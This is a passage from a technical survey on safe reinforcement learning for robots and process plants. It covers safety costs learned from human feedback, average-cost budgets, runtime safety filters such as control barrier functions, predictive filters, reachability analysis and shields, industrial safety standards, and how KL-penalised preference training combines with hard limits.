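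The shape of the distribution is a less convincing explanation for the driving results. On two simulated highway tasks with a budget of 0.1, PbCRL's costs were 0.07 and 0.08, while the standard model exceeded the budget on both. But on the one task for which Li and colleagues report how far each learned distribution was from the true one, the two methods were almost equal, at 5.9 and 6.0. Something other than a better fit to the tail may therefore explain PbCRL's lower costs.

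### Who gave the labels

In the PbCRL experiments with robots and cars, the feedback came from a program that knew the true costs and the budget. It answered 20,000 queries for each method, 18,000 of them about stored recordings. Those recordings came from an agent trained on the true cost, which would not exist in a real application. People provided labels only in a small additional test on a language model.

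Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes feedback without noise or inconsistencies. They tested how wrong labels affected the distance between the learned and true cost distributions on Goal. With 5% of the labels wrong, PbCRL's distance rose from 16.8 to 24.5. With 10% wrong, it reached 36.8, close to the standard model's 42.7 with perfect labels. With 30% wrong, PbCRL was slightly worse than the standard model. They did not report whether the policies still met the budget.

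People may label obvious dangers consistently enough, as the two labellers in the DROPJ driving experiment did when judging whether a car had left the road in a short clip. But a PbCRL label on Goal requires deciding whether an episode of 1,000 steps contains more than 20 collisions, which a person watching a video could easily get wrong.

### RLSF: counting harmless steps as unsafe

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, proposed asking people a simpler question. In their method, RLSF, a person sees an episode divided into segments and says whether each segment contains anything unsafe. Every step has a cost of either 0 or 1, and the engineer must know the budget in advance. To limit the number of questions, RLSF requests feedback only on episodes that contain enough unfamiliar states, so the questions become rarer as the policy stabilizes.

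RLSF gives each step the label of its whole segment. The cost model then learns to classify a step as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. Unsafe steps are always labelled correctly, but harmless steps that often occur near an accident, such as full cooling in an overheating tank, can be labelled unsafe.

This error is on the cautious side. Chirra and colleagues prove that, with enough feedback, the ideal cost estimate is never below the true cost, so a policy that meets the budget on the estimate also meets it in reality. The error is guaranteed to disappear only if people label every step separately.

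Overestimating cost can make the policy too cautious to perform its task well. In Li and colleagues' experiments on Goal, the RLSF policy's true cost was 8.20, within the budget of 20, but its learned cost was 89.52. The multiplier would keep rising in such a case, and the policy earned about a quarter of the return achieved by training on the true cost. Li and colleagues attribute this to feedback on whole episodes, the condition under which RLSF's error is largest. Chirra and colleagues recommend shorter segments for long tasks with rare violations and reported near-optimal results in their own tests, so the comparison probably understates what RLSF can do.

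### PreSa: learning from recordings alone

A cost model's errors can add up over a long episode, and the policy may learn to exploit them. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) avoids training a cost model or a reward model. Its method, PreSa, uses a fixed set of recorded segments, comparisons of how well each pair performs the task, and a safe or unsafe label for each segment.

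Like DPO, PreSa uses the ratio between the new policy's action probabilities and those of a reference policy, which it trains to imitate the recordings. It scores a segment's safety by summing the log-ratios over the segment and subtracting the average sum for all segments. A logistic function turns this score into a probability that the segment is safe. Training fits the policy to the comparisons while a Lagrange multiplier keeps the average probability of the correct safety label above a chosen level. The policy therefore has to make the actions in safe segments more likely and those in unsafe segments less likely.

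This constraint applies to recorded segments, not to the new policy's own behavior. Gong and colleagues prove that a policy which classifies enough recorded segments correctly will also classify new ones well, and conclude that it will remain safe when deployed. This conclusion does not follow, because the proof assumes that new segments come from the same distribution as the recordings, and a policy that behaves differently will produce segments from a different distribution.

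In simulation, with labels computed from the true costs, PreSa exceeded the budget on 3 of the 17 tasks for which the paper gives detailed results. An adapted version of Safe RLHF exceeded it on 12, though it often earned more reward. PreSa's worst result was on a swimming robot with a speed limit, where it incurred nearly twice the permitted cost.

Gong and colleagues also had real people label recordings of simulated cars at an intersection and in a U-turn. Evaluators then judged new drives without knowing which method had produced them. They rated 85% of PreSa's drives safe, compared with 63% for the adapted Safe RLHF and 77% for a policy trained on overall preferences without safety labels. Each percentage covers only about 60 drives, so the gap between 85% and 77% may be due to chance. This test is the most direct evidence here for learning a safety limit from human feedback in a control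 task.

### Limits that many people share

People who want different things from a machine may still agree on what is dangerous. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) uses this agreement to learn a safety limit from ordinary comparisons, without safety labels. It assumes that each person's reward consists of a personal part and a large shared penalty for unsafe actions. If the penalty outweighs any possible difference in the personal part, everyone prefers every safe episode to every unsafe one.

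A single reward model trained on all the comparisons would learn this shared preference, but it would also learn the goals of whoever contributed most. In one example, most users wanted a robot to stand still and a minority wanted it to move fast. Adding a reward model trained on their comparisons to a new task's reward would bias the robot towards standing still.

Lin and Brown therefore infer groups of users from the comparisons and train a separate skill for each type of preference. For a new task, a higher-level policy chooses among the skills and learns only from the task reward. If all the skills avoid danger, a policy that switches between them should too.

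Across six simulated tasks, two versions of the method averaged 2% and 3% of the violations of a policy trained on the task reward alone. Their task performance was 92% and 93% of that of a method that knew the true safety penalty. Adding the two rewards with equal weight gave 5% of the violations and 82% of the performance. The worst result was on a reaching task, where one version had 17% of the violations of the policy trained on the task reward alone.

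All the comparisons came from simulated users who shared the same safety rules. Real operators may disagree about how close to a limit is too close, and violations increased when the researchers reversed some of the simulated answers. The method also has no budget to set, so an engineer can reduce violations only by making the choice of skills more conservative.

### HC-RLHF: testing the average before release

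A policy can also appear to meet its budget by luck, because engineers estimate the average from a limited number of episodes. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this problem for language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains the model with a deliberately pessimistic cost, equal to the measured average plus a multiple of the standard deviation. It then tests the finished model on $m$ prompts set aside for the purpose and calculates an upper confidence bound:

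$$U = \bar c + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$

where $\bar c$ is the average cost in the test, $s$ is its standard deviation, and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the chosen confidence. If $U$ is within the limit, HC-RLHF returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the engineer can keep the old model.

With a permitted failure rate of 10%, none of 30 trials returned a model that exceeded the limit. This agrees with the theory, although a true failure rate just under 10% could still plausibly produce no failures in 30 trials. In a separate test of five increasingly strict limits, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF met three, but the researchers ran each case only once.

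The guarantee covers the average learned cost, so it depends on the cost model. Chittepu and colleagues trained theirs only on comparisons, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses. They set the cost limit at zero, but comparisons alone don't make zero the boundary between safe and harmful replies. They also note that the guarantee assumes the mix of prompts will be the same after release as in the test. For a machine, the equivalent assumption would be that the workpieces, loads and weather stay the same as in the test.

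The t-test also assumes that the average of the test episodes is roughly normally distributed, and rare disasters can break this assumption. Suppose the tank usually spends half a minute per batch above 90 °C, but one batch in a thousand stays above it for the full ten hours. The true average is 1.1 minutes, which is over a budget of one minute. A test of 100 batches would include no such batch 90% of the time, and the policy would then almost certainly pass.

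Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that needs only a known maximum cost. For a ten-hour batch, the maximum is 600 minutes. If the measured average were half a minute, the test would need more than two million batches to show with 95% confidence that the true average is below one minute. RAD, another follow-up to Safe RLHF, constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*.

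### What a budget permits

Goal adds one unit of cost for each collision in an episode of 1,000 steps, so PbCRL's policy met its constraint with a cost of 18.50 while hitting obstacles an average of 18.5 times per episode. The budget of 5 in the speed-limit tasks allows the robot to exceed the limit on five steps per episode. Such budgets are useful for comparing algorithms, but 20 collisions per run would be unacceptable for a robot that works near people.

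A budget $\kappa$ does place some limit on bad episodes. If costs are never negative, then by Markov's inequality the share of episodes that have a cost of $x$ or more is at most $\kappa/x$. With a budget of 20 collisions per episode, up to a fifth of episodes could have 100 or more. To ensure that at most one episode in 10,000 has any collision, the budget would have to be 0.0001. The bound does not apply to learned costs that can be negative, because safe episodes can then offset bad ones.

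Low and Kumar instead constrain the share of episodes that are safe, so that many episodes with little or no violation cannot offset a few with severe violations. They require a share of 90%, because requiring 100% would make the policy highly conservative. This allows up to one episode in ten to be unsafe, however serious the violation. A script with access to the true limit generated their labels.

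A budget of zero would be equivalent to a hard constraint if the cost were correct and never negative. In practice, a Lagrange multiplier cannot guarantee that the policy meets a zero budget. Training adjusts the multiplier using violations in the sampled episodes, and once these become too rare to appear in the sample, the algorithm cannot distinguish a policy that never breaks the limit from one that does so once in 100,000 episodes. The multiplier has no effect after training, so if the tank is at 89 °C and the policy is about to close the coolant valve, nothing in the method checks that action first.

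## Enforcing a limit at every time step

A safety filter checks each action just before the machine carries it out. The filter must check that the action won't break a limit immediately and that it leaves a moving machine enough room to stop before reaching one.

### The safe set

In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe a car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car is still within its limit because it has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state within the limits, from the safe set, which contains only states from which the machine can stay within the limits indefinitely. Similarly, if the stirred tank is already just below 90 °C, full cooling may come too late to keep it under that temperature.

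Every state in the safe set has at least one action, within the machine's physical capabilities, that leads to another state in the set. A filter that always picks such an action never runs out of them. If the policy proposes $u_{\text{prop}}$ in state $x$, the filter solves

$$\min_u \|u-u_{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x,u)\in\mathcal{S},$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the safe set and $f$ is a model that predicts the next state. A proposal that already leads to a state in $\mathcal{S}$ passes unchanged.

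This argument applies wherever the proposal came from, so the limit holds even if the policy learned from a flawed reward model or moved far from its reference policy. The hard part is finding $\mathcal{S}$, and the table lists the main ways to do it. Its first three rows largely follow a comparison in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026).

| Filter | The engineer supplies | Work in advance | Work at each step | Guarantee, if the assumptions hold |
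|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | Model and a suitable function | Finding the function, often by hand | One small optimisation | The state stays in a set that is usually smaller than the largest safe set |
| Predictive safety filter | Model, limits and a small set of resting states | Little | Optimising a whole plan | A safe backup plan always exists |
| Reachability analysis | Model, limits and a bound on disturbances | Very heavy, and exponential in the number of state variables | Looking up a value | The state stays in nearly the largest safe set, whatever the disturbance |
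| Shield | Finite model and logical rules | Solving a game over all states | Looking up the permitted actions | The finite model never breaks the rules, or does so with a bounded probability |

### A robot approaching a wall

A control barrier function $h$ is non-negative on the safe set. The filter limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h .$$

With a positive constant $\alpha$, $h$ may fall quickly while it is large, but not at all once it reaches zero.

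Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a wall and can set its speed $v$ towards the wall directly. Let $h = d - 0.5$, where $d$ is the distance in metres. Then $dh/dt = -v$, and with $\alpha = 2$ per second the condition becomes $v \le 2h$. At 1.0 m from the wall, $h$ is 0.5 and the robot may move at up to 1.0 m/s. If the policy outputs 1.5 m/s, the filter reduces it to 1.0 m/s, while an output of 0.8 m/s passes unchanged. The permitted speed falls to 0.5 m/s at a distance of 0.75 m and to 0.2 m/s at 0.6 m. If the robot starts at 1.0 m and the policy always outputs more than the permitted speed, the filter slows the robot as it nears the limit, and after one second it is still about 7 cm from the limit.

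In most machines, the controller must choose several actions at once, such as steering and speed. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) shows how to do this when the actions enter the dynamics linearly, as forces and torques usually do. The barrier condition is then a linear inequality in the actions. Finding the closest permitted action means minimising a squared distance under linear inequalities. This is a quadratic program, and standard software solves small ones very quickly.

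The wall example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, which real robots cannot do. Following $v = 2h$ means slowing down at a rate of $2v$, or 2 m/s² at a speed of 1.0 m/s. If the brakes can slow the robot at only $b = 0.5$ m/s², its stopping distance from that speed is $v^2/(2b)$, or 1 m. The filter has allowed a speed at which the robot stops only as it reaches the wall.

The barrier function therefore has to subtract the stopping distance whenever the robot is moving towards the wall:

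$$h_b = d - 0.5 - \frac{v^2}{2b} .$$

At 1.0 m from the wall, $h_b$ reaches zero at 0.71 m/s, which is now the highest safe speed. The filter also has to act on the acceleration $a$, because that is what the robot controls. Since $dh_b/dt = -v - va/b$, the condition becomes

$$a \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h_b}{v} - 1\right).$$

With $\alpha = 2$ as before, a robot 1.0 m from the wall and moving at 0.4 m/s may accelerate at up to 0.35 m/s². At 0.5 m/s it may hold its speed but not accelerate, and at 0.6 m/s it must brake at 0.27 m/s² or more. At 0.71 m/s it must brake at 0.5 m/s², the most the brakes can deliver, so a permitted action always exists.

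In simulated driving, Ames and colleagues first used a barrier function for cruise control that kept the car at least 1.8 seconds behind the one in front, but the filter required harder braking than the comfort limits allowed. They replaced it with a function that leaves enough room to brake within those limits. For lane keeping, where the car may drift at most 0.9 m from the centre of the lane, their function takes the distance left before that limit and subtracts the distance the car needs to stop moving sideways.

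Few machines have a simple formula for stopping distance. In *A Learning-Based Framework for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Janwani, Daş and colleagues (2023) instead simulate a backup manoeuvre, such as stopping or turning as sharply as possible, and build the barrier condition from the simulated path. The manoeuvre respects the motor limits, so the quadratic program has a solution. A single manoeuvre can be too cautious, so they gave a tracked robot several and trained a network on drivers' labels to choose the one that best fits what the driver is trying to do. Human feedback only affects which manoeuvre is chosen, so a wrong choice should inconvenience the driver without making the robot unsafe, provided that the new manoeuvre is still safe from the robot's present state.

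### Keeping a backup plan

At each time step, a predictive safety filter approves an action only if it can find a complete plan that ends somewhere safe, so it needs no formula for the whole safe set. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) presents a filter designed for use with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

1. It searches for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the policy's proposal, keeps every predicted state within the limits, and ends in a terminal set where a simple controller is safe forever.
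2. If it finds one, it carries out the first action and stores the rest as a backup.
3. If it finds none, it carries out the next action of the stored plan. When that plan runs out, the machine is in the terminal set and the simple controller takes over.

If the model is exact, one successful plan at the start is enough to keep the machine safe. For an uncertain model, Wabersich and Zeilinger surround each predicted state with a region that contains the true state with a chosen probability, and tighten the limits accordingly. The machine then stays within its limits for the whole run with at least that probability.

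For the robot near the wall, the terminal set could be all states in which it stands still at least 0.5 m from the wall. If the robot can decelerate at up to 0.5 m/s² and each plan covers one second, the filter can approve speeds of only about 0.5 m/s, even in an empty hall, because a faster robot cannot stop within the plan. Longer plans allow higher speeds but take longer to compute, and Hobbs and colleagues note that they also make predictions more sensitive to noise. Model predictive shielding, a variant that needs less computation, simulates one fixed backup policy instead of searching for the best plan.

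### Computing the largest safe set

Reachability analysis works out the largest safe set from the dynamics. For each state, it computes the smallest margin that the machine will ever have if it acts as well as possible from then on. Let $\ell(x)$ be the present margin, such as the distance to the wall minus 0.5 m. The value $V$ satisfies an equation that *CrossSafe* (2026) sets out:

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_u V\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big\} .$$

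The machine can stay within its limits from exactly those states where $V(x) \ge 0$. For the robot moving towards the wall, the best action is full braking, which gives $V(x) = d - 0.5 - v^2/(2b)$. Reachability analysis thus produces the corrected barrier function without anyone guessing its form.

It can also account for gusts, slopes and other disturbances by treating the problem as a game. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) describes a game between a controller that maximizes the margin and a disturbance that minimizes it. The resulting guarantee covers every disturbance within the assumed bound.

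The usual computation stores $V$ on a grid. With 100 values per variable, the robot's distance and speed need 10,000 grid points. A seven-joint arm has 14 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, so it would need $10^{28}$ points. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) calls grid methods intractable in practice beyond about five variables.

Once $V$ is available, the simplest filter lets the policy act unchanged while $V$ is positive and switches to the best safe action when $V$ reaches zero. The robot near the wall would drive freely until the last moment, then brake as hard as it can. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) presents a smoother version that picks the action closest to the policy's proposal among those that keep $V$ from falling. That rule would be too strict far from the boundary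 because it would forbid any approach to the wall. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes a hybrid that lets $V$ fall while it is large, as a barrier function does.

### Shields for discrete models

Some limits concern the order of events. For example, a plant's feed valve might have to stay closed until the coolant pump has run for a minute. Temporal logic is a notation for such limits, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced an algorithm that turns them into a filter called a shield.

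Computing a shield requires a model with finitely many states. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) describes the computation as a game in which the controller and its surroundings are opponents. A state is safe if the controller has a strategy for staying within the limit from then on, whatever the surroundings do. The shield blocks every action that could lead out of the safe states.

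For a machine with continuous temperatures or positions, the engineer must first divide the states into a finite number of cells. The guarantee applies to the real machine only if this finite model allows for everything the machine can do. The 2017 shielding paper describes the need for such a model as the method's main downside.

Analysing every combination of state and action in advance can take enormous amounts of time and memory. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead analyses only the states that the machine could reach soon, and computes for each action the highest probability of avoiding a violation over the next $k$ steps. This takes less computation, but it can't detect that an action will lead to a violation after step $k$. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its shield keeps the probability of a violation below a chosen level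 even when the model's probabilities are inexact.

### When the guarantee fails

All these guarantees depend on conditions, and the table shows what happens to the robot when one of them fails. Unless stated otherwise, the robot is 1.0 m from the wall and travelling at 0.71 m/s, the highest speed the corrected barrier function allows.

| The guarantee assumes that | Example of a failure | Result |
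|---|---|---|
| The model is correct | A wet floor reduces braking from 0.5 to 0.4 m/s² | The robot stops 0.38 m from the wall |
| The sensors are correct | The distance reading is 0.1 m too high | It stops 0.40 m from the wall |
| The barrier function respects the motor limits | The engineer uses $v \le 2h$, which allows 1.0 m/s | It reaches the wall |
| The filter runs on time | The computer stalls for 0.2 s | It stops 0.36 m from the wall |
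| A permitted action exists | A forklift approaches from behind, and the robot must keep clear of that too | No action meets both conditions, and the quadratic program has no solution |

Engineers can allow for the first two failures with a margin. Designing for brakes of 0.4 m/s² gives protection on a wet floor and lowers the highest speed at 1.0 m only from 0.71 to 0.63 m/s. Even without a margin, a barrier function can limit the violation. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a set somewhat larger than the intended one.

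Predictive filters can fail more abruptly. In *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), Wabersich and Zeilinger warn that a minor deviation from the model can leave the filter without a valid plan. They add a second optimisation that permits but penalises constraint violations. It always has a solution, and it steers the machine back to states where the original filter works.

The filter also needs the right limit. If an engineer leaves a fragile pipe out of the limit, the filter won't stop the robot from hitting it. If the limit comes from a cost model trained on human feedback, the filter enforces the model's mistakes too.

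### Learned filters

Reinforcement learning can approximate the reachability value $V$ for machines that are too complex for $V$ to be computed on a grid. The guarantee then holds only up to the learning error, which is usually unknown.

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a filter of this kind for a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints. One network predicts the worst harm that will follow an action if the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards. The tests measured harm by how far any part of the robot's body entered a region representing a person. Another network corrects the policy's action as little as possible while keeping the predicted harm at or below zero. If no action achieves that, this network moves towards the action with the least predicted harm, so it still outputs an action when a quadratic program would have no solution. The researchers trained the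 walking policy with the filter in place, a choice discussed in the section on joining the methods.

In one task, the robot followed speed commands near protected regions, and in the other someone also pushed it at the start. For comparison, the researchers applied a barrier function to a simplified model of the robot's motion. The gain is the constant $\alpha$. Each percentage is based on 4,096 episodes.

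| | Walking: safe episodes | Walking: return | Pushed: safe episodes | Pushed: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Barrier function, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Barrier function, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered return in the walking task and was unsafe in only about two episodes. Every walking episode began in a position from which standing still would have been safe, so an exact filter would have had no violations. In the pushing task, FAITH led the best barrier function by 38 episodes, which could be chance. FAITH's return was lower there because the robot gave up its balance and fell away from the person.

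In a simpler experiment, safety depended heavily on the training settings. The machine had only a position, a speed and a limited acceleration, much like the robot near the wall, so the researchers could compare the learned filter with the exact safe set. FAITH was safe in every episode that started inside the set, but almost no episode was safe when safety had a quarter of its usual weight during training. A barrier function that ignored the braking limit kept 99.95% of episodes safe with a gain of 0.5, but none with a gain of 3.

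Zhang, Singh and colleagues state that FAITH has no formal guarantee because of learning errors and other approximations. They ran it on a real Unitree G1 humanoid near a stack of boxes. The robot recovered from a light push and fell away from the boxes after a hard one, but they report no failure rates. Engineers wrote the reward and the harm function by hand, so the work tests a learned policy with a learned filter, without human preferences or a KL penalty.

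Some learned filters come with a proof. In *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) train a network to evaluate state and action together, so the filter needs no model of the machine while it runs. If the network learns from a controller that is already safe and its learning error can be bounded, tighter limits restore the guarantee. The version trained by reinforcement learning has no such guarantee, because its error could in principle be unbounded.

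### A filter on a 23-tonne loader

In *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026) put a predictive safety filter on a real construction machine. The loader weighs 23.2 tonnes and bends in the middle. Its only sensors are a GPS receiver, a steering sensor and a motion sensor. The controller cannot measure the gear or the hydraulic pressure, which makes an accurate model difficult to build.

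The researchers avoided that problem by splitting control into two levels. One policy, trained by reinforcement learning on recordings of the machine, adjusts the engine and brakes 100 times a second to follow a speed command. Under that policy, the loader responds predictably enough for a few simple equations to describe it. A second learned policy chooses the speed and steering commands four times a second, and the filter checks them using those equations.

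Without the filter, the loader strayed up to 1.91 m from its intended path in three test drives, which would be too far in a narrow corridor. The filter requires every plan to end with enough room to stop. The paper's formula gives a stopping distance of 3.3 m at a steady 2 m/s, and the filter adds an allowance for the swing of the machine's two halves. The filter also enlarges each obstacle by the biggest prediction error found in recorded drives.

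Roullier and colleagues prove that the loader stays clear of obstacles as long as the prediction error does not exceed that margin. Their proof follows the backup-plan argument. However, the margin is the largest error observed, and the error could be larger at a muddier site.

They compared three ways of choosing the correction on a simulated obstacle course. The basic filter, which considers only the next command, kept the loader safe but made it jerk back and forth in front of the first obstacle without ever getting past it. A filter that stays close to the policy's whole sequence of commands finished in 177 seconds with an average tracking error of 3.60 m. Their own version, which also penalises distance from the policy's intended path, finished in 137 seconds with an error of 1.49 m and came no closer than 1.08 m to an obstacle.

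In the test on the real machine, the researchers drew the path 0.75 m from the corridor walls to force the filter to act. The sides of the loader stayed at least about 0.5 m from the walls, and the loader returned to the path afterwards. The filter averaged 0.28 seconds per cycle, slightly over its 0.25-second target. One cycle took 0.59 seconds, although the stopping formula allows for only one 0.25-second period of delay, but the loader was moving slowly at the time. This was one run in working conditions, with no unfiltered run in the same corridor for comparison. It is good evidence that a predictive filter can work with learned controllers on heavy equipment, but it does not establish a failure rate. The rewards were again written by hand.

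### How industry separates protection from control

Engineers used a similar arrangement long before learned policies. *Certified Control* (2021) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller runs alongside a simple, thoroughly verified one. Engineers work out a recovery region, from which the simple controller can always keep the machine within its limits. A decision module switches to the simple controller before the machine leaves that region. Engineers can then retrain the complex controller without verifying the protection again.

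Simplex is one form of runtime assurance, the general term for checking and overriding a controller during operation. Verifying the backup controller in advance can be difficult. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show that checks at run time can replace this verification, so even a neural network can serve as the backup. The protective software still has to run, however, and *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design does not protect against a crash of an operating system that both controllers share.

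The best-known success is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers of an automatic system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot said that pilots would probably switch the system off after a single false alarm. The designers therefore asked pilots to dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and used the results to make the system act only in the last 1.5 seconds. Operators of a robot or a plant could likewise switch off a filter that intervenes too often.

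The international standard IEC 61511 (second edition, 2016) covers this kind of protection in process plants. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic unit and valves or switches, and the standard requires it to be separate enough from the ordinary control system that a fault in that system cannot disable it. On the stirred tank, a second thermometer might shut the feed valve at 85 °C regardless of what the policy does. The engineer assigns each safety function, such as this shutoff, a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. A level 2 function, for example, may fail between one in 1,000 and one in 100 of the times the plant needs it.

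ISO 10218 is the corresponding standard for industrial robots, with one part for manufacturers and another for the companies that install them. ISO revised both parts in 2025 and added the requirements for robots that share a workspace with people, which had been in a separate document. One permitted method, speed and separation monitoring, is like the wall example, except that the obstacle is a person who can move. The robot must stay far enough away to cover the distance it travels while reacting and stopping, the distance the person could walk in that time, and the measurement error. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the robot from the example would need about 3 m at 0.71 m/s if a person were walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, before any allowance for measurement error.

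These protective functions are much cruder than the filters above. Most of them stop the machine or shut a valve, and this simplicity makes it possible to estimate how often they fail. A filter that solves a difficult optimisation problem four times a second, or relies on a neural network, is much harder to certify. On a plant or a robot today, it makes sense to put such a filter between the policy and the certified system, where it can correct most bad actions gently, so that the emergency stop is needed only for the cases it misses.

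## Joining preference learning, the KL penalty and a safety filter

A safety filter works with a policy trained by any method, so an engineer could fine-tune a controller on human preferences and add the filter after training. This is one of four ways to combine a safety limit with preference training, and the table compares what each one guarantees.

| Where the limit enters | While the policy learns | In use | Main weakness |
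|---|---|---|---|
| A penalty in the reward | No guarantee | No guarantee, though larger penalties should make violations rarer | The right size depends on the scale and errors of the learned reward |
| An average-cost constraint | No guarantee | Approximately meets a budget averaged over episodes | Permits individual violations |
| A filter added after training | No guarantee | The limit holds at every step, if the filter's assumptions hold | The policy has not learned to work with the filter |
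| A filter kept in place during training and use | The limit holds at every step, on the same condition | Same as during training | The policy may come to depend on the filter |

With a penalty or an average-cost constraint, a single policy has to learn both the task and the limit, and the two can pull its updates in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the simple simulated machine they had used to check their FAITH filter, with a reward that was highest outside the safe region. Fixed penalties traded safety against reward. The results of a method with Lagrange multipliers varied widely between training runs. The policy trained with the filter in place got more reward than any other equally safe method.

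### Derivation: the ideal policy under a KL penalty and a hard limit

The closed-form solution for the KL penalty extends easily to a hard limit. Suppose the controller makes a single decision and may choose only from a set of safe actions. The derivation is the same as before, except that every sum now runs over safe actions only:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z_{\text{safe}}}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\hat r(a)/\beta}\ \text{ for safe } a, \qquad \pi^*(a) = 0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

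The best policy is thus the reference policy with unsafe actions removed and the rest reweighted by the exponential of the learned reward. For example, suppose a feed valve has learned rewards of 1, 2 and 4 for low, medium and high feed, and $\beta = 1$. High feed is unsafe, but the reward model does not reflect this.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 70% | 25% | 5% |
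| KL penalty alone | 29% | 29% | 42% |
| KL penalty, and 13.5 subtracted from the reward for high feed | 51% | 49% | 0.0001% |
| KL penalty and a hard limit | 51% | 49% | 0 |

With only the KL penalty, the unsafe action becomes eight times as likely as before. Subtracting about 13.5 from its reward lowers its probability to one in a million. In this ideal solution, making the action another ten times rarer requires subtracting only 2.3 more, so a large penalty looks like an easy substitute for a hard limit.

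In practice, the engineer does not know how large the penalty has to be. If the reward model overrates high feed by another 6 points, the policy takes that action about 400 times as often under the same penalty. The policy also learns about the penalty only by violating the constraint, either during training or in a simulator. The hard limit keeps the probability of an unsafe action at zero whatever the reward model predicts, but setting it requires knowing which actions are unsafe.

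The limit lowers the best achievable value of the objective by $-\beta\ln(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability that the KL-penalised policy would take an unsafe action without the limit. With $q = 0.42$, the loss is 0.55. When $q$ is near zero, the loss is too.

When one decision leads to the next, an action counts as safe only if it keeps the machine in the safe set. The value $Q$ of an action then includes future rewards and KL penalties, on the assumption that all later actions are safe too:

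$$\pi^*(a|s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,\mathbf{1}[a \text{ is safe in } s]\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta} .$$

With the safety filter in place, the KL penalty discourages the policy from entering states where the reference policy would mostly act unsafely. If the reference policy chooses safe actions with probability $p_{\text{safe}}(s)$, restricting the policy to safe actions in that state incurs a penalty of at least $-\beta\ln p_{\text{safe}}(s)$. With $\beta = 1$, this is 0.05 when 95% of the reference policy's choices are safe and 4.6 when only 1% are. If none are, the formula has no solution. This could happen when the only safe action is emergency braking and nobody demonstrated it.

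### The formula in practice

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) published a closed form of this kind in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*. Their method, FISOR, uses fixed recordings to train one network that estimates reachability values and another that estimates future reward. It then trains a diffusion policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving each one a weight. In states from which the machine can stay safe, a safe action's weight is the exponential of its advantage (how much better it is than the state's average), and an unsafe action's weight is zero. In the remaining states, the weights favour the actions that most reduce the violation.

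Unlike the derivation above, FISOR estimates its reward values from all the recordings, without requiring later actions to be safe. An action can therefore look valuable because of an unsafe continuation that the policy will never be allowed to take.

Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on 26 simulated tasks with cost limits of 5 or 10 per episode. It was the only method to stay within the limit on every task. It was designed to produce zero violations, but its average cost was zero to two decimal places on only seven tasks. On one task where a car pushes an object, its cost was 89% of the limit. FISOR's formula excludes unsafe actions exactly, but its networks only approximate that formula. FISOR used no human preferences because the benchmark supplied the rewards and costs.

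Small errors in $Q$ can also have large effects. An error of 1 multiplies an action's weight by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 for $\beta = 1$ and 148 for $\beta = 0.2$. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani and Kumar, 2026) shows that the variance of the policy's updates grows exponentially with such errors when training uses these weights. Its method instead follows the gradient of the value function while keeping the policy near the recorded behaviour, so the variance of the updates grows only linearly with the variance of the errors.

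### Derivation: removing unsafe actions or replacing them

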